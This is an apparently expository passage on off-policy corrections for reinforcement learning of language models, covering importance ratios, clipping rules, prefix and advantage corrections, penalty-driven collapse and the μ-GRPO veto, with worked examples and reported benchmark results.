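Importance sampling is a statistical technique from the 1940s, and *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) credits Doina Precup and her colleagues with bringing it to off-policy reinforcement learning. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) tested several estimators of one policy's performance that used data from another policy. They ran the tests on 100 randomly constructed environments with two actions per state. The policy being evaluated chose the first action 80% of the time, while the policy that generated the data chose it either 50% or 20% of the time.

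Multiplying returns by the product of ratios was generally slow and had high variance, even in this small setting. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes performed much better, although it introduces some bias. An unusually large weight then increases the denominator too, which limits its effect on the estimate.

Precup and colleagues also weighted each reward using only the ratios of the actions that came before it. This leaves the expected value unchanged because the later ratios average to 1. It can help when some rewards arrive before the end, but a language model usually gets its reward at the end, so the weight still includes every ratio.

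Retrace limits the ratios themselves. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, designed it to learn values, like Q-learning. At each step it computes a *temporal-difference residual* $\delta_t$: the reward plus the estimated value of the next state under π, minus the current estimate. It then adds the residuals to the estimate, each with a product of truncated ratios:

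$$Q(s_0,a_0) \leftarrow Q(s_0,a_0) + \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t} c_i\Big)\delta_t\right], \qquad c_i = \lambda\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\right)$$

No factor exceeds 1 (λ is a constant between 0 and 1), so the product of the factors can't either. Truncation also doesn't change the values that the update converges to. If $Q$ already holds the correct values for π, every residual averages to zero however μ reached that state, so the expected update leaves $Q$ unchanged for any choice of weights. Munos and colleagues prove that the expected update moves $Q$ closer to those values for any pair of policies, as long as each factor lies between zero and the full ratio.

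*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that truncating at 1 prevents an exponentially large factor in the variance. But one small factor shrinks the weight on everything after it, and *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that later steps cannot reverse this, so learning can be slower than necessary.

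V-trace, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in 2018 for systems that collect data and train in parallel, also uses truncated ratios. It trains a critic on the corrected returns and computes the policy's advantages from them, but weights the policy update by the ratio of the current action alone. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) note in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* that the guarantees of both methods concern the learned values. A policy-gradient weight multiplies an advantage that usually does not average to zero, so truncating the weight can change the direction of the update as well as its speed.

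### What a token ratio omits

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio. For the token at position $t$, the full-response ratio splits into three factors:

$$w(y) = \underbrace{\rho_1\cdots\rho_{t-1}}_{\text{reaching the text}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\rho_t}_{\text{choosing the token}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\rho_{t+1}\cdots\rho_T}_{\text{continuing from it}}$$

The token ratio keeps only the middle factor. It corrects for how likely π is to produce this token given the preceding text, but not for how likely π is to produce that preceding text.

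Suppose an earlier version of a model began half its solutions by guessing an answer, and the current version does so 1% of the time. After the guess, both versions give every token the same probability, so each of these later tokens has an importance ratio of exactly 1 and gets its full update. These tokens appear in half of the old responses but would appear in only 1% of on-policy responses, so their updates carry 50 times too much weight, which measurements on the later tokens alone would not reveal.

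Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the exact weight for a token-level update:

$$\nabla J = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho_1\cdots\rho_t\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;A^\pi_t\big]$$

This *prefix ratio* has no factor for the continuation because $A^\pi_t$ already measures how well π would do after choosing the token, compared with its average from that point. GRPO instead calculates advantages from the rewards of complete responses, whose continuations μ generated. If the old model usually chose a sound method and then got the last step wrong, GRPO penalises the method, even if the current model would complete it correctly. A token ratio with a GRPO advantage therefore corrects for neither the earlier tokens nor the continuation.

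The omitted factors equal 1 when π and μ are the same, so the error is small for nearly fresh data. The error grows with response length and the distance between the policies.

### Limiting the weight

The alternatives trade bias against variance in different ways. The table shows the weight each rule gives the last token of a 1,000-token response in which one token near the middle has a ratio of 0.5 and all the others have 0.99.

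| Rule | Weight on token $t$ | Last token | When the gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-response ratio | $\prod_{i=1}^{T}\rho_i$ | 0.00002 | As the response becomes very unlikely under π |
| Prefix ratio | $\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i$ | 0.00002 | As the text up to the token becomes very unlikely |
| Token ratio | $\rho_t$ | 0.99 | As the token itself becomes very unlikely |
| Truncated token ratio | $\min(\rho_t, c)$ | 0.99 | As the token itself becomes very unlikely |
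| PPO's clipping | $\rho_t$ or 0 | 0.99 | Once $\rho_t$ passes the limit in the direction of the update |
| GSPO | $\big(\prod_{i=1}^{T}\rho_i\big)^{1/T}$ or 0 | 0.989, or 0 if penalised | Once the average ratio passes the limit, for all tokens together |
| CISPO | $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})$ | 0.99 | Only as $\rho_t$ approaches 0, and only if the lower limit is 0 |

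The full-response ratio is unbiased and has the variance calculated above. The prefix ratio is also unbiased if the advantage is correct for π. Its variance is lower for early tokens, because the product has fewer factors, but nearly the same for late ones. A plain token ratio removes the product and its variance, but does not correct for the prefix or the continuation.

Truncation adds a further bias by undercounting whatever π now favours by more than a factor of $c$. In the three-response example, a cap of 2 reduces C's weight from 3.5 to 2. The expected gradients become +0.325, −0.009 and −0.316, compared with +0.412, −0.006 and −0.406 on-policy. C's gradient has the right sign, unlike in the naive update. The mean squared weight falls from 2.87 to 1.22.

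PPO's clipping drops a token's gradient only once the policy has moved the token's probability far enough in the direction of its advantage, up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. Clipping does not limit the weight when the probability has moved the opposite way. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 keeps its weight of 50, so clipping does not remove the variance from such tokens.

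Clipping can also turn zero-mean noise into bias. Bai and colleagues consider a token whose ratio is above the upper limit and whose true advantage is zero. Noise makes the estimated advantage $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability. Clipping discards the positive estimates and keeps the negative ones, so the average is $-\sigma/2$ instead of zero.

With stale data, a token's ratio to μ may be outside the range before the trainer has made a single update on the batch. Decoupled clipping, which the asynchronous training system AReaL uses, therefore measures movement from a more recent reference policy $\pi_k$ and corrects separately for the distance between $\pi_k$ and μ:

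$$\frac{\pi_k}{\mu}\,\min\Big(r\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\Big), \qquad r=\frac{\pi}{\pi_k}$$

All the probabilities here are for one token given its preceding text, so the prefix remains uncorrected.

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and applies PPO's clipping to the whole response. The geometric mean greatly reduces the variance, but it discards most of the information about how likely the response is. If every token ratio is 0.99, GSPO's weight is 0.99 for a response of any length, while the actual ratio is 0.90 for 10 tokens and about $10^{-44}$ for 10,000. Because the geometric mean stays close to 1, GSPO needs a narrow clipping range. Lei and colleagues use limits of 0.998 and 1.002.

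CISPO, a 2025 method from the developer MiniMax, keeps a gradient for tokens that PPO's clipping would discard. It limits each token's weight, treats that weight as a constant and multiplies it by $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, the weight can range from 0 to 5, so a rewarded token with a ratio of 6 has a weight of 5, whereas PPO would give it no gradient. When the lower limit is zero, the bias is the same as with truncation. When it is above zero, CISPO also gives extra weight to tokens that π has nearly stopped producing.

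### Restoring some of the prefix

MinPRO, Lei and colleagues' own method, adds information about the prefix without multiplying all the ratios. It multiplies the token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens:

$$\rho_t\cdot\min_{i<t}\rho_i$$

It then limits the result to between 0 and 5, as in their version of CISPO. In the 1,000-token example, the last token has a weight of about 0.5. A single token that π would rarely choose is enough to shrink the updates on every later token, even without a long product.

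This minimum is a rough substitute for the prefix ratio. It can only stay the same or fall as the response gets longer, so late tokens tend to have lower weights even when π is about as likely as μ to write the prefix. If π has become much more likely than μ to write the prefix, the exact weight would be large, but a single low token ratio still makes MinPRO's weight small.

The tests used Qwen3 base models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The trainer made 16 updates per batch and held batches back to increase the staleness. These are the average scores of the 8-billion-parameter model over seven benchmarks:

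| Staleness (updates) | GRPO | GSPO | CISPO | M2PO | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| 32–47 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| 64–79 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

M2PO, a clipping method designed for stale data, limits the second moment of the importance weights. With nearly fresh data, the methods scored within 1.5 points of each other. In the two rows with staler data, GRPO and GSPO lost about ten points, while MinPRO lost at most one. At a staleness of 256 to 271 updates, MinPRO scored 57.2, about two points below its result with nearly fresh data. On the 14-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 32 to 47 updates, MinPRO scored 62.6, M2PO 62.1, CISPO 61.7, GSPO 60.4 and GRPO 51.6. The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model also had higher and steadier training rewards with MinPRO.

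The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so a run can score well even if its training later collapses. CISPO's training collapsed on the 8-billion-parameter model with both fresh and delayed data, despite its good scores in the table. The half-point differences between the leading methods are too small to show which is best. Their advantage over GRPO on stale data is much larger and appears on both models with published scores.

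Lei and colleagues also tried the exact prefix product, limited to the same range of 0 to 5. At a staleness of 64–79 it scored 52.7, compared with 58.3 for MinPRO, 57.3 for the geometric mean of the prefix and 54.0 for the arithmetic mean. It also scored below the plain token ratio in CISPO. The exact product did worst even though it is the closest to the theoretical weight, probably because its extreme values made it too noisy and left many tokens at the limits.

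### Correcting the advantage

The continuation needs a different correction. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call the problem *advantage staleness*: a token can have the right weight while its advantage still reflects how the old policy would have continued. Their method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction, trains a critic $V$ and weights later residuals by clipped token ratios $\bar\rho_j$. With the settings they use, the advantage is

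$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = r_j + V_{j+1} - V_j$$

If all the $\bar\rho_j$ are 1, the critic learns the value of continuations sampled from μ. With unclipped ratios, its target is the value of continuations sampled from π, but the estimates are noisier. With clipped ratios, the target is the value of a policy between μ and π, whose token probabilities are proportional to $\mu\bar\rho$.

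COPC also sets the policy gradient to zero for any token whose ratio is outside a chosen range, whether the token is rewarded or penalised. The two corrections interact. If $w$ is the weight after this masking and $\hat A$ the estimated advantage, the error in their product is

$$w\hat A - \rho A^\pi = (w-\rho)A^\pi + \rho(\hat A - A^\pi) + (w-\rho)(\hat A - A^\pi)$$

The last term contains both errors, so it may help to loosen one correction when tightening the other. At staleness levels of 8, 12 and 16, Hu and colleagues found that widening the clipping range in the advantage improved accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition when the mask was narrow but reduced it when the mask was wide.

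The main tests covered mathematics with tools, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and search, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Method | Mathematics with tools | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.63 | 37.40 |
| V-trace | 45.35 | 37.80 |
| AReaL | 48.26 | 41.80 |
| COPC without corrected advantages | 48.11 | 40.80 |
| COPC | 50.29 | 44.57 |

COPC's lead comes from the corrected advantages, since without them it is slightly worse than AReaL on both tasks. The full method remained stable throughout training on search, where most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in the run. In a separate test on AIME 2025, it reached similar final accuracy at staleness levels from 8 to 64. It takes only about 1% longer per step than asynchronous PPO, but PPO already has a critic, which a team using GRPO would have to add.

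COPC does not correct for how likely π is to reach a given prefix. The ideal update in Hu and colleagues' analysis uses the token ratio, so an update could match it exactly and still give too much weight to text that π would rarely reach. MinPRO addresses the prefix, but its advantages come from μ's continuations. The two methods could in principle complement each other, but neither set of experiments combines them.

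### Getting the stopping point right

Another option is to accept that the update is inaccurate along the way and make sure that it stops at the right policy. Cao and colleagues call an update *consistent* if the optimal policy is a stationary point, meaning a policy that the expected update leaves unchanged. This is weaker than being accurate. They study updates that weight whole responses and subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Without a KL penalty, such an update can be consistent only if its weights at the optimal policy match the full-response ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. (The exception is a response whose reward equals the baseline, which contributes nothing anyway.)

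A KL penalty changes the optimum and makes another route possible. Bai and colleagues maximise expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is a copy of the policy that stays fixed for a number of updates. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x)$$

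The normalising constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so at $\pi^*$ the reward minus the log-ratio penalty is the same for every response to that prompt, including responses sampled from an old policy.

Bai and colleagues' method, Proximal KL, subtracts from each token's advantage the log-ratio penalties for that token and those after it, then multiplies the difference by the token ratio to μ. At $\pi^*$, the difference depends only on the text before the token, so it acts like a baseline and its contribution to the update averages to zero when weighted by the token ratio. They prove that $\pi^*$ is the only policy with this property if μ covers all the relevant text and the model can adjust its token probabilities freely enough. The theorem does not strictly apply to the practical version, which limits each penalty, may ignore penalties from distant tokens, and normalises rewards within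 groups.

Proximal KL had a higher average over eight mathematics benchmarks than a version of GRPO with decoupled clipping in all seven off-policy comparisons, by at most 2.58 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 48.13% against 47.17% at a staleness of 4, and 48.35% against 46.13% at a staleness of 16. The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model are averages over three seeds, but the 4-billion-parameter results have no reported spread, so a one-point gap is weak evidence on its own. With on-policy data, the two methods performed about equally.

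In another set of runs, the generator received new weights only once every 64 updates. CISPO collapsed on the models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and training with unclipped token ratios collapsed on the larger two of these. Proximal KL kept its gains at every size. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Proximal KL reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates, compared with about 640 for GRPO.

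The importance weights seem to matter in this method. When Bai and colleagues replaced the token ratio with a geometric mean over the response, or removed the ratio, accuracy on held-out problems fell substantially during training. Both variants kept the KL penalties. They tested this in only one setting, the 1.7-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 16.

### Good responses that have become unlikely

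Even a perfect correction can make learning slow, because it reinforces rare good responses as weakly as on-policy training does. If a correct response has probability 0.2 under μ but 0.001 under π, its weight is 0.005, so each copy in the old data has almost no effect on the update.

A model with one logit shows how much time this can take. Let the correct response have probability $p$ and reward 1, and every other response reward 0. The importance-weighted gradient on the logit is $p(1-p)$, while the naive gradient is $0.2(1-p)$. With the same small step size, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes roughly 25 times as many updates with the weights as without them. In this case the bias of the naive update is useful, since it keeps reinforcing an answer the model should give more often.

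The token-level methods have the same difficulty. If a correct solution contains one unusual step with a ratio of 0.1, MinPRO multiplies the weight of every later token by 0.1 or less. COPC's mask removes the policy gradient from the unusual step if 0.1 is outside the allowed range. PPO's clipping keeps a rewarded token with a low ratio, but the token's weight is still only 0.1. Raising CISPO's lower limit would preserve more of the reinforcement, but it would also preserve penalties on responses the model has already stopped giving. Some methods therefore use different rules for rewards and penalties.

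## Why a penalty on a response the model no longer gives does not stop

The naive update applies the same formula to rewards and penalties. On fixed data, a reward pulls the policy towards a definite target, but a penalty only pushes it away from a response, and nothing in the formula stops the push once the policy has moved far enough.

The naive expected gradient, $\sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, is the exact gradient of

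$$L(\pi) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\log\pi(y)$$

so naive training climbs $L$, whatever happens to the expected reward $J$. $J$ can never exceed the highest available reward. $L$ has no upper bound if μ gives any probability to a response with a negative reward. As $\pi(y)$ approaches zero, $\log\pi(y)$ falls without limit, and the negative reward turns that into an unlimited rise. Le Roux and colleagues give this as the reason that naive REINFORCE eventually degenerates, and in their experiments it did improve at first and then collapse.

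In the three-response example, $L = 0.2\log\pi_A - 0.6\log\pi_B - 0.2\log\pi_C$. Each tenfold cut in B's probability adds 1.38 to $L$, however rare B already is. But when B's probability is 0.01, reducing it to zero would raise expected reward by at most 0.02, and only if all of that probability went to A.

$L$ can even rise without limit while the model gets worse. A policy that gives A and B one time in a million each, and the wrong answer C the rest of the time, has an expected reward of almost exactly −1, but its $L$ is 5.5, compared with 2.6 for the current policy. Making A and B rarer would raise $L$ further, because the data contains B three times as often as A.

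Without the negative rewards, $L$ does have a maximum. Suppose μ gave two correct responses with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, each earning +1, and the trainer ignores all other responses. The expected gradient on each correct response's logit is $\mu_k - 0.2\,\pi_k$, which is zero when the policy gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. This is the old policy's distribution over its correct responses, and further training on the same data leaves the policy there.

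### How each penalty prepares the next

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse what happens when a trainer applies the same penalised sample again and again. They measure how far the policy has moved away from the sample by its *surprisal*, $D = -\log\pi(y)$, which is 0.7 nats for a response with probability 0.5 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. Let $G$ be the squared length of the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to the logits. With step size $\eta$ and a fixed negative advantage $\hat A$, every reuse of the sample satisfies

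$$D_{t+1} \ge D_t + \eta\,|\hat A|\,G_t, \qquad G_{t+1} \ge G_t$$

The first inequality means the response becomes less likely each time. The second means the next push is at least as strong as the last.

Both follow from $D$ being a convex function of the logits, like the inside of a bowl. A penalty moves the policy up the side of the bowl, where the slope never gets gentler. Reinforcement moves it down towards the flat bottom, so the updates get smaller as the response becomes likely, provided the steps are small enough not to overshoot.

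In a softmax policy, the derivative of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to the response's own logit is $1 - \pi(y)$, which approaches 1 as the response's probability approaches zero, so the push from the penalty stays bounded. In Gaussian policies, which are common in robot control, the push grows in proportion to the distance between the policy's mean and the penalised action, and repeated penalties make that distance grow geometrically.

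Lowering a response's logit at a steady rate is enough to shrink its probability exponentially. Huo and colleagues show that the log-odds of a repeatedly penalised response fall at a rate of $c\,q\,(1-\pi(y))$, where $q$ is the weight of the penalty in the data and $c$ is a number between 1 and 2 that depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Once the response is rare, this rate is roughly constant, so each tenfold reduction in its probability takes about the same number of updates.

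On-policy training slows down instead. Take a prompt with two responses that the old policy gave equally often, where the right one earns 0 and the wrong one −1. With a step size of 0.1 and expected gradients, the wrong response needs roughly this many updates for each fall in probability:

| Fall in probability | Naive off-policy updates | On-policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 31 | 66 |
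| 0.1 to 0.01 | 25 | 470 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 23 | 4,500 |
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 23 | 45,000 |

The extra speed is harmless here because the only other response is the right one. A language model has a huge number of other responses, and they all depend on the same weights, so penalizing a response the model no longer gives also changes the probabilities of the responses it still gives.

### Three balances of reward and penalty

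Real batches also contain rewards, which may be strong enough to counteract the penalties. Huo and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that the data and advantages stay fixed, that the trainer can reuse them indefinitely, and that there is no importance ratio. Their result applies to one context at a time, which for a language model could be a prompt and the text so far, with the next token as the action.

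Let $p_k$ be the total positive advantage that the data gives token $k$, weighted by how often it occurs, and $q_k$ the total size of its negative advantage. Adding these over all tokens gives $p$ and $q$. For a softmax whose logits can move freely, the expected gradient on logit $k$ is

$$(p_k - q_k) - (p - q)\,\pi_k$$

and it is zero for every token when $\pi_k = (p_k - q_k)/(p - q)$. Whether the policy settles there depends on which of $p$ and $q$ is larger:

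- In the positive-dominant regime ($p > q$), the policy settles at this point, as long as the formula gives every token a probability between 0 and 1. Otherwise there is no finite resting point.
- In the balanced regime ($p = q$), the second term vanishes and the gradient is constant. The logits drift at a steady speed forever, unless rewards and penalties cancel for every token.
- In the negative-dominant regime ($p < q$), any resting point is unstable, and the policy moves away from it after the smallest disturbance.

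Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, X and Y, with rewarded weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Without penalties, Y's probability would settle at one third. The table shows the effect of different penalties.

| Penalty on X | Penalty on Y | Regime | What happens to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive-dominant | Settles at 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | Positive-dominant | Falls towards zero |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Balanced | Falls towards zero |
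| 0.5 | 0.4 | Negative-dominant | Falls towards zero from below 67%, rises towards 100% from above it |

In the first row, the penalties help and then stop. The second row shows that this isn't guaranteed even when most of the advantage is positive, because each token must itself receive more reward than penalty. A complete response that the checker always marks wrong gets no reward, so the probability of that whole response cannot settle above zero in any regime. In the last row, the outcome depends on where training starts. A policy that starts with Y at 70% ends up always choosing Y, even though the data favours X.

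GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, which would put the naive update in the balanced regime. *ASymPO* (2026) describes this cancellation as the intended source of stability and argues that asynchronous training can break it. The loss multiplies each advantage by the response's negative log-probability under the current policy, which can become much larger for penalised responses than for rewarded ones.

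The balance also holds only for the group as a whole. If one response makes a mistake at its fiftieth token that no other response makes, every token after that mistake has a negative advantage, and no other response continues from the same mistake with a positive advantage to offset it.

Huo and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulated task with a Gaussian policy. Most of the collapses still occurred when they removed the penalties on actions near the current policy, but none occurred when they removed or capped the penalties on distant actions. This is strong evidence about Gaussian policies, where the gradient from a penalty grows with distance, but weaker evidence about language models, where the gradient only does not shrink. In a separate check on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, a fixed penalty still produced a substantial gradient on the failed responses that the model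 was least likely to give.

### What clipping prevents, and its price

Huo and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to GRPO, because the importance ratio shrinks the penalty on a token as the token becomes unlikely. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the penalty stops once the token's probability has fallen by a fifth.

This seems to be enough when the data is moderately stale. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with 32 updates per batch. Over two seeds, GRPO's clipping and GSPO reached 52.1% to 53.8% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the on-policy reference. The naive update and unclipped token ratios reached 46.3% to 49.1%.

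In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates per batch, compared with about four in a typical GRPO run. Each stored response is used in only one of these updates, but all the responses come from the same old policy and many share its habits, so the updates penalize those habits repeatedly.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the standard range of 0.8 to 1.2 kept training stable, but accuracy levelled off as π moved away from μ and more tokens fell outside the range and lost their gradient. Tian and colleagues then widened the range to between 0 and 5. This range never stops a penalty, and it stops reinforcement only when a token's ratio exceeds 5. The model learned quickly at first, which shows that the old responses were still useful, but collapsed partway through the run.

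Tian and colleagues changed both limits at once, so this comparison alone cannot show which caused the collapse. *BAPO* (2025) reports separate tests of each limit. Raising the upper limit, which admits more unlikely tokens with positive advantages, improved performance. Lowering the lower limit, which admits more unlikely tokens with negative advantages, reduced performance and made the model's outputs lose variety faster. Tian and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the penalties contributed, because the average ratio of penalised tokens dropped sharply in the runs that collapsed and stayed close to 1 in the stable ones.

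### The damage comes from the tokens that follow

The penalised tokens with the lowest ratios seem the most likely cause. To test this, Tian and colleagues defined a *trigger* as a token with a negative advantage and a ratio below a very small threshold, such as 0.0001. They then trained with the wide clipping range and dropped different parts of each penalised response that contained a trigger, while keeping rewarded responses complete.

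| Part of the penalised response that the trainer dropped | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the triggers | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| Everything after the first trigger, except further triggers | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

The second and fourth rows distinguish between the two explanations. Dropping the triggers did not prevent the collapse, but keeping them and dropping the ordinary tokens that followed did.

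The penalty continues because a token ratio measures only the change in that token's probability and leaves out the change in the probability of the tokens before it. Suppose a penalised response of 200 tokens has a ratio of 0.00001 at token 50 and a ratio of 1 everywhere else. Token 50 correctly receives a hundred-thousandth of its penalty, but the 150 tokens after it receive their full penalty. A prefix ratio, which multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one, would reduce the penalty on those 150 tokens by the same factor.

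For the rest of the batch, the stored data keeps supplying penalized responses that the model no longer gives, and clipping based on each token's own ratio cannot detect this.

Tian and colleagues also prove that the mismatch between the prefixes in the data and the prefixes π would write can be arbitrarily large even when every later token has a ratio of 1. The proof does not show that this mismatch causes harm. In their two-token example, both policies give the second token a probability of 1, so penalising it produces no gradient. The evidence that these tokens cause the collapse comes from the masking runs, which used one model and one kind of task.

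### The veto

The method that Tian and colleagues built on this finding is called μ-GRPO. (The μ in the name is their symbol for the number of updates per batch, which is $N$ here.) Training proceeds in a few long stages:

1. The current policy generates all the responses for the stage, and the system stores the probability of every token.
2. The generation engine shuts down and frees its memory.
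3. The trainer makes 1,024 updates on the stored responses, with the wide clipping range of 0 to 5.
4. Before each update, it checks every penalised response in the batch. If any token has a ratio below 0.0001, the whole response contributes nothing to that update.

The last step, the *veto*, drops the whole response, which Tian and colleagues chose for simplicity. Dropping only the tokens after the trigger worked about as well, with the three stable masks scoring between 47.6% and 48.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

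They trained five models on mathematics problems for 4,096 updates each and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. M2PO is the clipping method for stale data that also appeared in the comparison with MinPRO.

| Model | GRPO, N = 4 | GRPO, N = 1,024 | M2PO, N = 1,024 | μ-GRPO, N = 1,024 | Hours, GRPO at N = 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
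| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

With ordinary clipping, moving from 4 to 1,024 updates per batch lowered scores by 4 to 9 points. μ-GRPO recovered all of that loss on four models and most of it on Qwen3-Base-8B, where it finished 2.1 points below standard GRPO. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so the differences of less than a point between μ-GRPO and standard GRPO on three of the models are weak evidence that either method is better.

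μ-GRPO saves time by switching between generation and training four times over 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 times for standard GRPO, which lets it use all of the memory for generation during each generation phase. Total training was 1.53 times faster on average, somewhat less than the "around 2×" in the abstract. Qwen3-Base-8B was the only model in the table to train more than twice as fast, and it was also the one that lost accuracy.

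In a test outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on a programming benchmark rose from 8.2% to 38.6% in 45.7 hours with μ-GRPO, and to 39.3% in 98.9 hours with GRPO. In another run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, generation and training worked in parallel on separate chips, with a maximum lag of 1,024 updates for μ-GRPO and 4 for GRPO. Accuracy was almost the same (47.7% and 47.9%), but the trainer spent only 0.6% of its time waiting for responses with μ-GRPO, compared with 24.2% with GRPO.

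The veto removed few tokens, averaging between 0.2% and 4% over the four stages, depending on the model. Most of the removals came early. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, it removed 15% of tokens in the first stage and less than 0.4% in each later stage. With four updates per batch, it removed none.

Even with the veto, old data does not stay useful indefinitely. When Tian and colleagues kept the total at 4,096 updates and varied the number of stages, accuracy was 47.3% with 512 updates per batch, 48.0% with 1,024, 46.1% with 2,048, and 45.7% with a single batch for the whole run. Removing the upper clipping limit lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 43.6%, so keeping such a run stable takes more than controlling the penalties.

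None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks have answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) offers some support from a much larger model. It describes a similar rule, which drops a penalised response when the KL divergence between μ and π on it is too high but keeps all rewarded responses, and reports that this stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs. This rule uses the divergence over the whole response, whereas a single extreme token is enough to trigger the veto.

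### How many penalties to remove

A more drastic solution is to drop penalties altogether. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes collapse more to how updates act on individual tokens than to the mismatch between policies, and proposes training only on responses with positive advantages. This restores the finite target, but it also discards any information in the failed responses.

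Le Roux and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than a method that also used wrong ones. Huo and colleagues varied the strength of the penalties in a simulated task. As the penalties grew from zero, reward in new situations first rose above the level that positive examples alone could reach, then declined, and finally collapsed. Because they designed the task so that the best policy lay beyond the one that training on positive examples alone aims for, the result shows that moderate penalties can help but doesn't show how often they do.

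Tian and colleagues studied the same question in a language model by varying the veto threshold. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.6% with the veto at a ratio of 0.000001, 48.0% at 0.0001, 46.4% at 0.01 and 45.2% at 0.1. At 0.1, the veto removes a response if even one token has become ten times less likely, and many of the penalties it removes were evidently still helping the model somewhat.

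## Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so a penalty that lowers the probability of one response must raise that of at least one other. The update does not direct the removed probability to a better response. In the three-response example, a single penalty on B, the wrong answer that the model has nearly stopped giving, makes the correct answer less likely.

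Suppose the trainer draws one old copy of B with an advantage of −1 and takes a step of size 1 on the logits. The penalty moves each logit against the derivative of $\log \pi_B$, lowering B's logit by 0.99 and raising the others in proportion to their probabilities. The softmax then multiplies each probability by the exponential of its logit's change and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Multiplied by | Probability after | After, with importance weight |
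|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 29% | +0.29 | 1.34 | 21.5% | 28.9% |
| B (wrong) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 0.97% |
| C (wrong) | 70% | +0.70 | 2.01 | 78.3% | 70.2% |

B loses 0.8 percentage points, but C gains 8.3, and the other 7.5 come from A. Expected reward falls from −0.42 to −0.57. The last column shows the same step with B's importance weight of 1/60, which leaves A at about 29%.

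A step of size 1 is large, but small steps push in the same direction. If the trainer penalises response $b$ with a small step $\eta$, the log-probability of any other response $k$ changes by about

$$\eta\,(\pi_k - s), \qquad s = \sum_{j\neq b}\pi_j^2 \;-\; \pi_b(1-\pi_b)$$

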